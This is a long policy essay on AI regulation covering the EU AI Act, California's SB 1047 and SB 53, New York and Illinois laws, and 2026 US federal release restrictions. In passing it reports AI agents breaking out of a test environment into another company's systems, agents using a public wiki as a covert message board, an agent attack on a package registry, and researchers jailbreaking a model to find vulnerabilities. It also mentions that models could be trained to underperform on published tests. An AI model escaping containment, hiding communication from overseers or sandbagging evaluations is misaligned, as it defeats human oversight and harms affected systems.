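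A model can enter the strict category in two ways. If its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold with equivalent capabilities or impact, based on factors such as test results, the number of users and the tools the model can operate.

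The provider can contest the presumption by submitting, with its notification, well-supported arguments that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The burden of proof falls on the provider, which knows far more about its model than the Commission does. If the arguments don't persuade the Commission, the model stays in the strict category. Kutterer compares this with the Digital Services Act, under which a platform has to go to court to challenge its designation. She suggests that lawmakers allowed a rebuttal because so little was known about the risks peculiar to highly capable models.

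### Can "society as a whole" fit inside a model?

On a first reading, the act's definition of systemic risk covers the harms that Smuha found missing from the 2021 proposal. It includes actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole", if the harm can spread widely through products built on a model. The preamble mentions effects on democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

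But the definition also requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Kutterer asks whether this excludes known risks of smaller models, even once those risks become systemic. Her example is the document OpenAI published with GPT-4, which lists disinformation, bias, privacy violations, economic effects and overreliance, among other risks. Researchers had already found most of these in smaller models. One new risk was that GPT-4, when connected to other systems, could find dangerous alternatives to things its safeguards blocked.

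In the earlier example, hundreds of a country's websites replace reporters with machine-written articles, and readers gradually stop believing accurate news. A model from 2022 could write such articles. The damage grows because more sites publish them, not because the models gain a new ability. On a strict reading of the Act, the harm to society is real and foreseeable but isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, so no developer has to assess it. The same is true of automated lending, where a modest model is enough to turn away people with irregular work.

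There are reasonable replies to Kutterer. A stronger model may make an old risk much worse, for example by arguing with millions of people individually and changing their minds. The preamble mentions false and discriminatory content, so lawmakers probably didn't mean to exclude it. The Commission also accepts that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks because of their reach. This last reply is weaker than it seems, because even if reach brings another model into the strict category, the developer still has to look only for risks that meet the definition. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle how to read the act.

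The Commission already had another way to think about scale, in a study of Russian disinformation on large platforms that it published in 2023 and that Kutterer describes. The study measured severity by combining how dangerous the content was with how many people saw it. Very dangerous content could pose a systemic risk with a small audience, while milder content needed a large one. Under such a test, an ordinary risk can become systemic just by spreading. Kutterer cautions that the test can't be applied directly to models, whose output doesn't reach the public the way a platform post does.

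Lawmakers partly relied on the Digital Services Act to fill the gap. According to the AI Act's preamble, a very large platform or search engine that builds a model into its service will normally satisfy the AI Act by following the Digital Services Act's risk rules, unless a significant new risk appears. Kutterer objects that the platform may not have developed the model, and that smaller models outside the AI Act's strict category can create the same risks. A news site that publishes machine-written articles but is not a very large platform has no such duties under either law.

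Hacker proposed borrowing more from the Digital Services Act. Anyone could report illegal output to a model's provider, which would have to act on the report, and do so quickly if it came from an approved organisation. All providers of foundation models would also need a system for preventing illegal output. The EU had already adopted these workable tools for platforms, but negotiators left them out of the model rules. They would have helped against hate speech, but would have done little about articles that were lawful and mediocre.

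### The Code of Practice narrows the list

The act left much of the detail to a Code of Practice. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs drafted it, with comments from around 1,000 participants, including companies, researchers and campaign groups. Developers can show that they comply with the act by following the code, but those that don't sign it must show this in some other way.

The drafters had to turn "society as a whole" into a list of risks for companies to assess. They published three drafts and a final version, and the societal risks changed more than the others:

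| Version | Societal risks every signatory had to assess | Societal risks left to the developer's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Large-scale persuasion and manipulation, including disinformation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Further risks the developer identifies |
| December 2024 | Large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Further risks the developer identifies |
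| March 2025 | Harmful manipulation | Discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights and society |
| July 2025 | Harmful manipulation | Other risks to fundamental rights and society, which the developer must consider before deciding whether they are systemic |

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI remained compulsory throughout, under slightly different names.

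The first draft of the code came closest to covering the decline of trust in news. Its entry on manipulation mentioned misinformation as well as disinformation, and gave loss of trust in the media as an example. The final code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. This covers a government that uses a model to swing an election, but not publishers who only want cheap articles, because they have no strategy for changing what readers believe.

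Discrimination moved from the compulsory list to the optional one in March 2025. The legal reason was that the act's definition covers risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and discrimination is hard to describe that way because small models discriminate too. Kutterer had raised this worry a year earlier. Other EU laws also prohibit discrimination, and whether it happens often depends on how a customer uses the model. But those laws mostly deal with discrimination case by case, and Smuha had already explained why people often don't bring such cases.

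The Commission's examples varied in the same way. Its questions and answers of March 2025 give weapons development and loss of control as examples of systemic risk. Another version of the answer adds "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale". According to EU Reporter, the Commission's later guidelines again include threats to fundamental rights among the systemic risks that developers must assess and mitigate.

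Several lawmakers who had negotiated the act protested to the Commission that March, arguing that a code couldn't make parts of the law optional. The final version partly met their objection. Signatories must at least consider risks to fundamental rights and society, with discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and concentration of power among the examples. They then decide for themselves whether any of these risks is systemic, partly by judging whether it is specific to high-impact capabilities. A developer can therefore complete the procedure and list only the compulsory risks.

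Practical convenience may also have mattered, since companies already had evaluations for most of the risks they still had to assess. A developer can test whether its model finds software flaws or gives useful advice on growing a pathogen. It can also measure bias in the model's answers, but testing one model can't show whether lenders across a country are shutting out the same people.

Most of the leading Western developers signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

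### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties on models until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, uses these powers without waiting for national authorities. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

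The office soon faced its first test. In July 2026 OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported a complaint from Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the act, that the EU learned of this from a company's blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

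On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their stricter duties. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests went mainly to companies not already in informal contact with the office. The Commission hasn't said whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

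In September, OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The same month, researchers described an attack that OpenAI's agents had made in May on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI filed an incident report about the wiki. The act requires such reports "without undue delay", but the Commission wouldn't say when it received this one, and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the wiki incident for weeks before confirming it publicly.

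On 11 September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models. A recall would normally come only after a formal dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. By the time Regnier spoke, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

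A law about models suits these incidents fairly well, because each involved an identifiable developer and the harm came from what that developer's models could do without supervision. But the model rules fit less well when an incident happens during development, because the act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Providers of models with systemic risk must, however, also assess risks from development. The Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

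Enforcement has focused less on harms spread across society. Regnier described two strands to the August requests, one on safety and security, especially in the most advanced models, and the other on copyright and transparency. Neither is obviously about discrimination or trust in public information.

Anyone can now complain to the AI Office about a suspected breach of the rules on models, which is one of the rights Smuha wanted for citizens. Whistleblowers and businesses that build on a model have separate channels. The resident who no longer trusts the news could file a complaint without proving that she was injured, but she would have to say which duty the developer had broken. A developer that considered her problem and judged it not to be systemic may not have broken any.

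### An old threshold and delayed rules on uses

The 10^25 threshold has not changed since 2023, although the Commission can amend it without a new law. Regnier told the law firm Pinsent Masons that many models had probably passed the threshold, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that frontier capabilities were possible with less compute. He said the threshold should be adjusted over time and supplemented with capability tests. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and governments had urged an update and that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The Commission had not committed to changing the threshold.

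Raising the number would keep the strict category small, as lawmakers intended, but would exclude some models at least as capable as GPT-4. The think tank CERRE (2025) argues that the problem is wider, because the act assumes a fairly simple chain from model to system to deployer, while companies now combine several models in one product and train models on other models' output.

The EU amended the act in 2026, mainly changing its rules on uses. The amending law, known as the AI omnibus, delayed the rules on credit assessment and other high-risk uses. For AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, the delay lasts until August 2028. The law also banned, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Lawmakers can evidently still write a rule about a use quickly when the harm is specific and almost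 nobody defends it.

Because of the delay, the model rules became enforceable before the high-risk rules, even though the high-risk rules were the core of the 2021 proposal and the model rules were added late. This may be partly because the model rules involve only one regulator and a few dozen companies, while the high-risk rules rely mostly on national authorities. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would act as the contact point. The AI Office can already demand the test results of the model behind a bank's chatbot, but if the bank uses a high-risk system to decide who gets credit, its duties towards the people it refuses don't begin until 2 December 2027.

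## 2024 to 2026: California's vetoed bill and the turn from models to developers

As the EU was finishing the AI Act in 2024, California nearly adopted a stricter law for a smaller group of models. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have let the state sue developers that took too little care to prevent a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Over the next two years California, New York and Illinois passed milder laws, which based a developer's duties partly on its revenue.

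### What SB 1047 would have required

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 FLOP and the computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, legislators added the cost condition during the session, after critics warned that falling prices would extend the bill well beyond frontier models. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the $100 million threshold would have changed only with inflation. A model that cost less to train would have stayed outside the bill, however capable it was, unless the legislature passed another law.

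The bill would have required developers to secure a covered model against theft and misuse before training it, and to be able to shut it down promptly. They would also have had to write a safety protocol explaining how they would test for severe risks and when they would order a shutdown, publish a redacted copy, and put senior staff in charge of following the protocol. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. They could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

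Courts already apply the standard of reasonable care in negligence cases. To decide whether a developer had met it, a court could have considered how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how the developer compared with others that made similarly powerful models. The safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul that May might therefore have helped set a legal standard.

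The duties changed as the bill moved through the legislature. An April version, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), let a developer judge for itself whether a model qualified for a "positive safety determination", which would have exempted the developer from most of the requirements. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later proposed removing this kind of exemption and adding outside audits, and the final bill did both. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Guide to SB 1047* that the final standard didn't require anyone to prove a model safe or prevent every harm.

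California's attorney general could have asked a court to enforce these duties before any harm occurred. If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation, on top of any damages. The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to cut them off.

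### What counted as a critical harm

The bill defined four kinds of critical harm. The first was mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second was mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The third was casualties or damage on the same scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The fourth was other grave harms to "public safety and security" of comparable severity.

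Suppose automated lenders in California turn away 100,000 people with irregular work, and each of them pays $6,000 more to borrow elsewhere. Their combined loss of $600 million exceeds the bill's $500 million threshold, but it would not have been a critical harm, because a lawful refusal is neither a cyberattack nor a crime, and expensive credit is hard to describe as a threat to public safety. Lowering the threshold would not have helped these applicants, because the bill counted only damage with particular causes.

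The town that ignores a warning about its contaminated water is a closer case, because people could die. But a court would have had to find that a covered model caused or materially enabled the deaths, and smaller models could have written many of the articles that led residents to lose trust.

### The arguments over the bill

Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms the bill addressed, and that large models could make it easier to shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon. Elon Musk supported the bill, while the California congresswoman Nancy Pelosi worried about its effect on innovation, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15.

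Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, attacked the idea of limiting "how much math you're allowed to do". He told a podcast that such limits rested on a mistaken belief that only a handful of big companies would make the most capable models, ABC News reported. The $100 million condition partly addresses this objection, since a company spending that much on one training run can probably afford a safety plan. But it would not have helped a start-up that depended on a larger company's free model if that company became afraid to publish the next one.

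Developers disagreed about the bill. OpenAI opposed it (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*) and argued that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic had asked for changes, and told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The bill was a particular problem for developers who publish their weights. Its shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, but its duty of reasonable care also covered unmodified copies in other people's hands and copies that others had combined with new software. The developer could not have stopped people from removing the safeguards on those copies. Dean Ball nevertheless wrote in a 2025 paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risks at the time, but that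 this could change. Reasonable care does not mean a guarantee, so a developer could have published a model after testing what it did without its safeguards. Still, nobody knew how a court would judge that decision after a disaster, and a cautious legal department might have advised against publishing.

Newsom argued in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether an AI system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, but applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

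Addressing Newsom's worry about small, dangerous models would take a better way of choosing which models to regulate, while addressing his concerns about critical decisions and sensitive data would take rules on uses, such as the bank's. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the 10^26 threshold and, like SB 1047, applies regardless of where people use a model. The two differ much more in their duties. SB 53 creates no new liability for harms caused by AI and concentrates on transparency and risk management, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Liability may therefore have mattered more to SB 1047's defeat than its focus on models did, although Newsom did not object to liability in his veto message.

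In his veto message, Newsom listed misinformation, online privacy and workforce disruption, which SB 1047 left out, among the current risks that other bills dealt with. He said he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks in the previous 30 days. JURIST describes three of these as laws on election-related content. A fake election video has a maker and someone who posted it, unlike the gradual loss of jobs across an industry.

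### The case for regulating the company

In a July 2025 paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that frontier AI laws should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. Their main argument is that some dangerous failures are not failures of any model. Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper.

A developer might discover a much better way to train AI but guard the secret badly, allowing a hostile government to steal it and build a powerful model of its own. Under a law that had regulators examine only the developer's models, they would find nothing wrong. They could also miss an employee's sabotage or the company quietly scrapping an internal safety procedure.

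Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer whose strongest model is a skilled autonomous agent but lacks dangerous, non-public knowledge of biology, which one of the company's weaker models has. Each model might seem safe when tested alone, but the agent could get the missing knowledge from the weaker model.

SB 1047 would have dealt with some of these problems. It required auditors to examine a developer's internal controls and protected employees who reported dangers. But its security requirements applied to covered models and their copies, so they probably would not have covered the theft of a training method. The bill also excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software unless the model materially contributed to the harm.

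Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American law often regulates financial institutions by features such as their size, because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. It regulates medicines product by product, because a pill usually can't become more dangerous through anything its maker does after it leaves the factory. An AI service is more like the bank's product, since its safety depends on continual monitoring and on how quickly the company responds to new attacks. The comparison to banks works less well for models with public weights, which are like pills in that the developer can't make copies safer or riskier once people have downloaded them.

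A company is also easier to define than a model. Ball's paper notes that developers update their models' weights almost every week, which makes it hard to say when a law requiring a report on each "new model" should apply. A company could instead report at regular intervals on any important new capabilities it had found, whatever it called its models. Ball also considers the few firms at the frontier relatively legible to the law. If that is right, legibility is at least as good a reason to regulate companies as to regulate models.

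Ball and Ramakrishnan cite o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, to show how badly compute identifies the frontier. They argue that the smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. They write that OpenAI released o1 shortly after the veto, but a preview and o1-mini came out on 12 September 2024, 17 days before it, and the full version followed in December. This timing doesn't affect their argument. The legislature had passed the bill in August, so its members could not have considered o1. Newsom could have, but his veto message doesn't mention it.

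Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. It would count only spending on broadly trained models that are meant, or could be expected, to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and they suggest that a legislature could instead count only compute spending, or combine a spending test with a compute threshold.

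### What three states enacted

California combined a compute threshold with one based on revenue instead of research spending. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 to avoid overburdening small start-ups, and the legislature later raised it to $500 million. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

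New York's legislature had passed its RAISE Act that June with the same two tests as SB 1047, 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing with legislative leaders to replace the cost test with California's test of $500 million in revenue, as the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains. In March 2026 she signed the amended act, which lowered the fines and left out the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will operate their models in those states as well as elsewhere.

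The texts are in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. They compare as follows:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
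| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, including affiliates | Same | Same |
| Duties of every frontier developer | Publish a basic report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Same report; incidents within 72 hours | Same report; incidents within 72 hours |
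| Extra duties of large frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risk assessments in the model reports; regularly send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Same, plus a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the law's running costs | Same, plus a yearly disclosure statement, a share of the costs and a yearly independent audit |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
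| Receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

All three laws still identify the developer through a model. A company could spend $10 billion a year on AI research and earn far more, but if it never trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, it would have no duties under any of them. Revenue only determines how many duties a frontier developer has. The safety framework must cover the company's frontier models, so a small reasoning model from the same company can fall outside it. The laws count the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the 10^26 FLOP threshold, but they don't mention inference compute.

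Some of the duties do concern the company as a whole. A large developer must describe its internal governance, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The security provision protects only weights, so it does not cover the stolen training method in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example. The laws also largely let developers decide when they have changed a model enough to need a new report, though each framework must explain how the company makes that decision.

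SB 53 contains unusually direct evidence for two of the four explanations. It requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, and to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These are criteria for legibility, and compute and revenue both meet them fairly well. According to the law's findings, the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but not all of them reported enough. SB 53 therefore made the companies' own promise compulsory. It does not prescribe "any particular standards" for what they disclose, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

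Illinois's auditors will have the same difficulty. They cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and they can see unredacted documents. But they check whether the company met the law's requirements and followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

The penalties are also much smaller than SB 1047's. New York can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one, and an engrossed version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* used the same amounts. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year. Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a first violation that caused harm would have exceeded $10 million even for the cheapest covered model.

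### Who stays outside

Company thresholds can miss newcomers. The state laws use the previous calendar year's revenue, so a start-up that earns $300 million in 2027 and $4 billion in 2028 would not have to publish a safety framework until 2029, even if it released a leading model well before then. Ball and Ramakrishnan's version includes planned spending, so it could cover a start-up before the company finishes its first large model.

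Revenue is an even worse guide to laboratories funded by investors. A laboratory that spent $1.5 billion a year on research and sold nothing would meet the $1 billion spending test, but in the three states it would have only the basic duties, and none if its best model stayed below 10^26 FLOP. A spending test would also miss some developers. A company that spent $900 million a year would fall below the threshold, yet it could train several models that each cost more than $100 million. SB 1047 would have covered any of those models that also exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

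A developer might also split itself into several companies to stay below a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to disregard such arrangements in corporate, labour and banking law, and that an evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. SB 1047 had a clause against corporate structures that purposely and unreasonably avoided liability, and the state laws add up the revenue of companies under common control. That seems adequate for subsidiaries, but it does not cover a large technology company that finances a laboratory without controlling it, because the funder's revenue would not count.

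Foreign developers who publish their models' weights are a more serious problem. The New York law applies to frontier models that operate even partly in the state, so it formally covers a foreign developer whose model a New York company downloads and runs. But the state has little power over a developer with no staff or property in the United States. It can't hold the New York company responsible as a frontier developer either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the term excludes businesses that only use, host or build on other developers' models. A law that targeted the model itself could at least apply to whoever ran it.

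Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for what to do if highly dangerous capabilities spread to many developers behind the frontier. They argue that strict limits on owning or using such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure and keep special rules for the leading companies, whose models would still create new dangers first. California's legislature similarly acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

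### The company and society's losses

The new laws moved some attention from the model to the company, but they also made it harder to include diffuse societal harm. They define catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a "single incident" in which the model gives expert help with a weapon, escapes control, or carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. The laws omit SB 1047's open category of other grave harms.

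The loan applicants' losses would now be excluded for an additional reason. Even if they reached $2 billion, they would come from many thousands of separate decisions rather than a single incident. Lost trust in the news doesn't come from a single incident either, and a reader's trust isn't property.

New York's choice of regulator shows how little shifting the target from models to developers achieved here. The state's Department of Financial Services already supervises banks and will now also deal with frontier developers, so it could be responsible for both the bank in the loan example and the developer of its model. But the RAISE Act requires the developer to report only on catastrophic risks and gives the bank no duties.

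A law on companies could require more. Ball's paper suggests that frontier developers could give the government and the public information on how people use their models, to help analyse the economy and the labour market. A developer whose models serve thousands of lenders might notice a change in lending that no single bank could see. The information would not cover banks that use their own software or downloaded models, and the developer might not know how many applicants the banks finally refused. It would still give officials some of the evidence they lack, but none of the three laws requires it.

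The EU's Digital Services Act also applies to companies, and it requires them to assess their effects on civic discourse and elections. California could have written a similar duty for large AI developers, although a court might have ruled that parts of it compelled speech. Instead, the state limited the duties to catastrophic risk, and New York and Illinois copied its definition of that term almost word for word.

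## 2026: control over named releases, and harms that still have no addressee

The three state laws make developers publish safety plans and report incidents, but none of them lets an official stop a release. In June 2026 the federal government found ways to stop releases without a new law. It made Anthropic withdraw two models already in use, and OpenAI agreed to hold back a third. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system, although Congress never enacted the licensing requirement that Sam Altman had asked for three years earlier.

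### A voluntary month of testing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June, about two months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The order covers the security of government networks and introduces the term "covered frontier model". It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and choose a cutoff, rather than setting a compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

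A developer may then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before even a limited release to "other trusted partners", and to choose those partners with officials. The order states that nothing in its section on this scheme authorises a mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks.

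Developers could check for themselves whether Biden's compute threshold applied to their models. A classified test of hacking ability measures the danger more directly, as critics of compute thresholds had wanted. But developers can't run it, so they have to ask the government whether their models are covered.

### Two models and one letter

Anthropic had opened Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations defending their own software.

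Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from both products, wherever they were, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both products off for everyone.

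The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but if they are right, withdrawing Fable 5 took away very little that an attacker couldn't get from other models.

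Both the dispute and its solution concerned a safeguard, which most definitions place in the system rather than the model. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI program that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access the next day. The German broadcaster DW reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter tied the decision to promises from Anthropic, including one to look for security problems proactively. Anthropic also publicly promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and computing power for testing them.

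### OpenAI's limited preview

On 25 June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A preview with about 20 companies began the next day.

Accounts of the government's role differ slightly. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that officials approved the participants, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company shared their participation with the government. Approval would be much closer to a licence than notification would. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step that shouldn't become the long-term default. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration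 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, reports that the administration had cleared a broad launch by 8 July.

No published order required OpenAI to agree. But Conner argues that OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two products overnight, and that a scheme is voluntary "in name only" when a company that refuses may be treated the same way. OpenAI may also have wanted good relations with the officials who were still designing the review process. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

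### Why a name is enough

The Commerce letter only had to name two products, whereas a statute on frontier models needs a definition that will still work for models nobody has built yet. The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the department tell one company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Officials didn't have to set a threshold, hold a public consultation or show that anyone had suffered harm. The company that received the letter could turn the models off itself, and did so that day.

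By contrast, an official who wanted to stop banks' automated lending from shutting out people with irregular work would have to write to thousands of banks, and it isn't clear what the official could order them to do.

But export law is an awkward basis for such a letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, yet restricted foreigners of every nationality. The law also treats the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but someone who chats with Fable 5 sees only its answers, never its weights or source code. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can train a copy on large numbers of answers, but the essay doubts this argument because regulators have not treated the mere possibility of extracting a technology as a release of it. Rozenshtein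 (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. At least one company sued over the order on 23 June.

The method also depends on the developer keeping control of its model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that once the weights are public, export controls have to work at other points. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was among the models that found the same vulnerabilities, and a letter to Anthropic had no effect on who could use it.

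### Criteria that outsiders can't read

The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but was still keeping it secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House's cyber office refused to hand over key documents in early November. Conner's October article lists what the public still didn't know, including which models the framework covers, who has been able to read it, and whether developers in it may share models with foreign governments. The last question is particularly important to Britain, whose AI Security Institute depends on voluntary access to American models.

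Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy favours the largest companies, because they have read the rules and most developers of open-source models haven't. A small developer can't plan a release around a test it knows nothing about. Conner worries about political favouritism. Hypothetically, an administration could secretly name one party's national committee a "trusted partner" before an election and refuse the other, and nobody outside the government could currently rule this out. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary in Transformer, suggests that the June letter had less to do with security than with the administration's feud with Anthropic over military use of its models. Outsiders can neither confirm nor dismiss this, because the criteria and evidence are unpublished.

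Some secrecy is reasonable because, if the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to do badly on them and attackers would learn what worried officials most. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes keeping the tests classified but publishing the level of computing power or capability that triggers a review, much as export rules set public limits for chips.

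Critics also want milder remedies. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that the United States has no standard process for judging a model's security risks and no proportionate way to respond to them. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal law, would let senior officials stop a model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under that rule, Commerce would have had to go to court by the evening of 15 June. The models might have stayed off while the judge decided, but the government would have had to produce its evidence within days. Anthropic, too, says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in statute.

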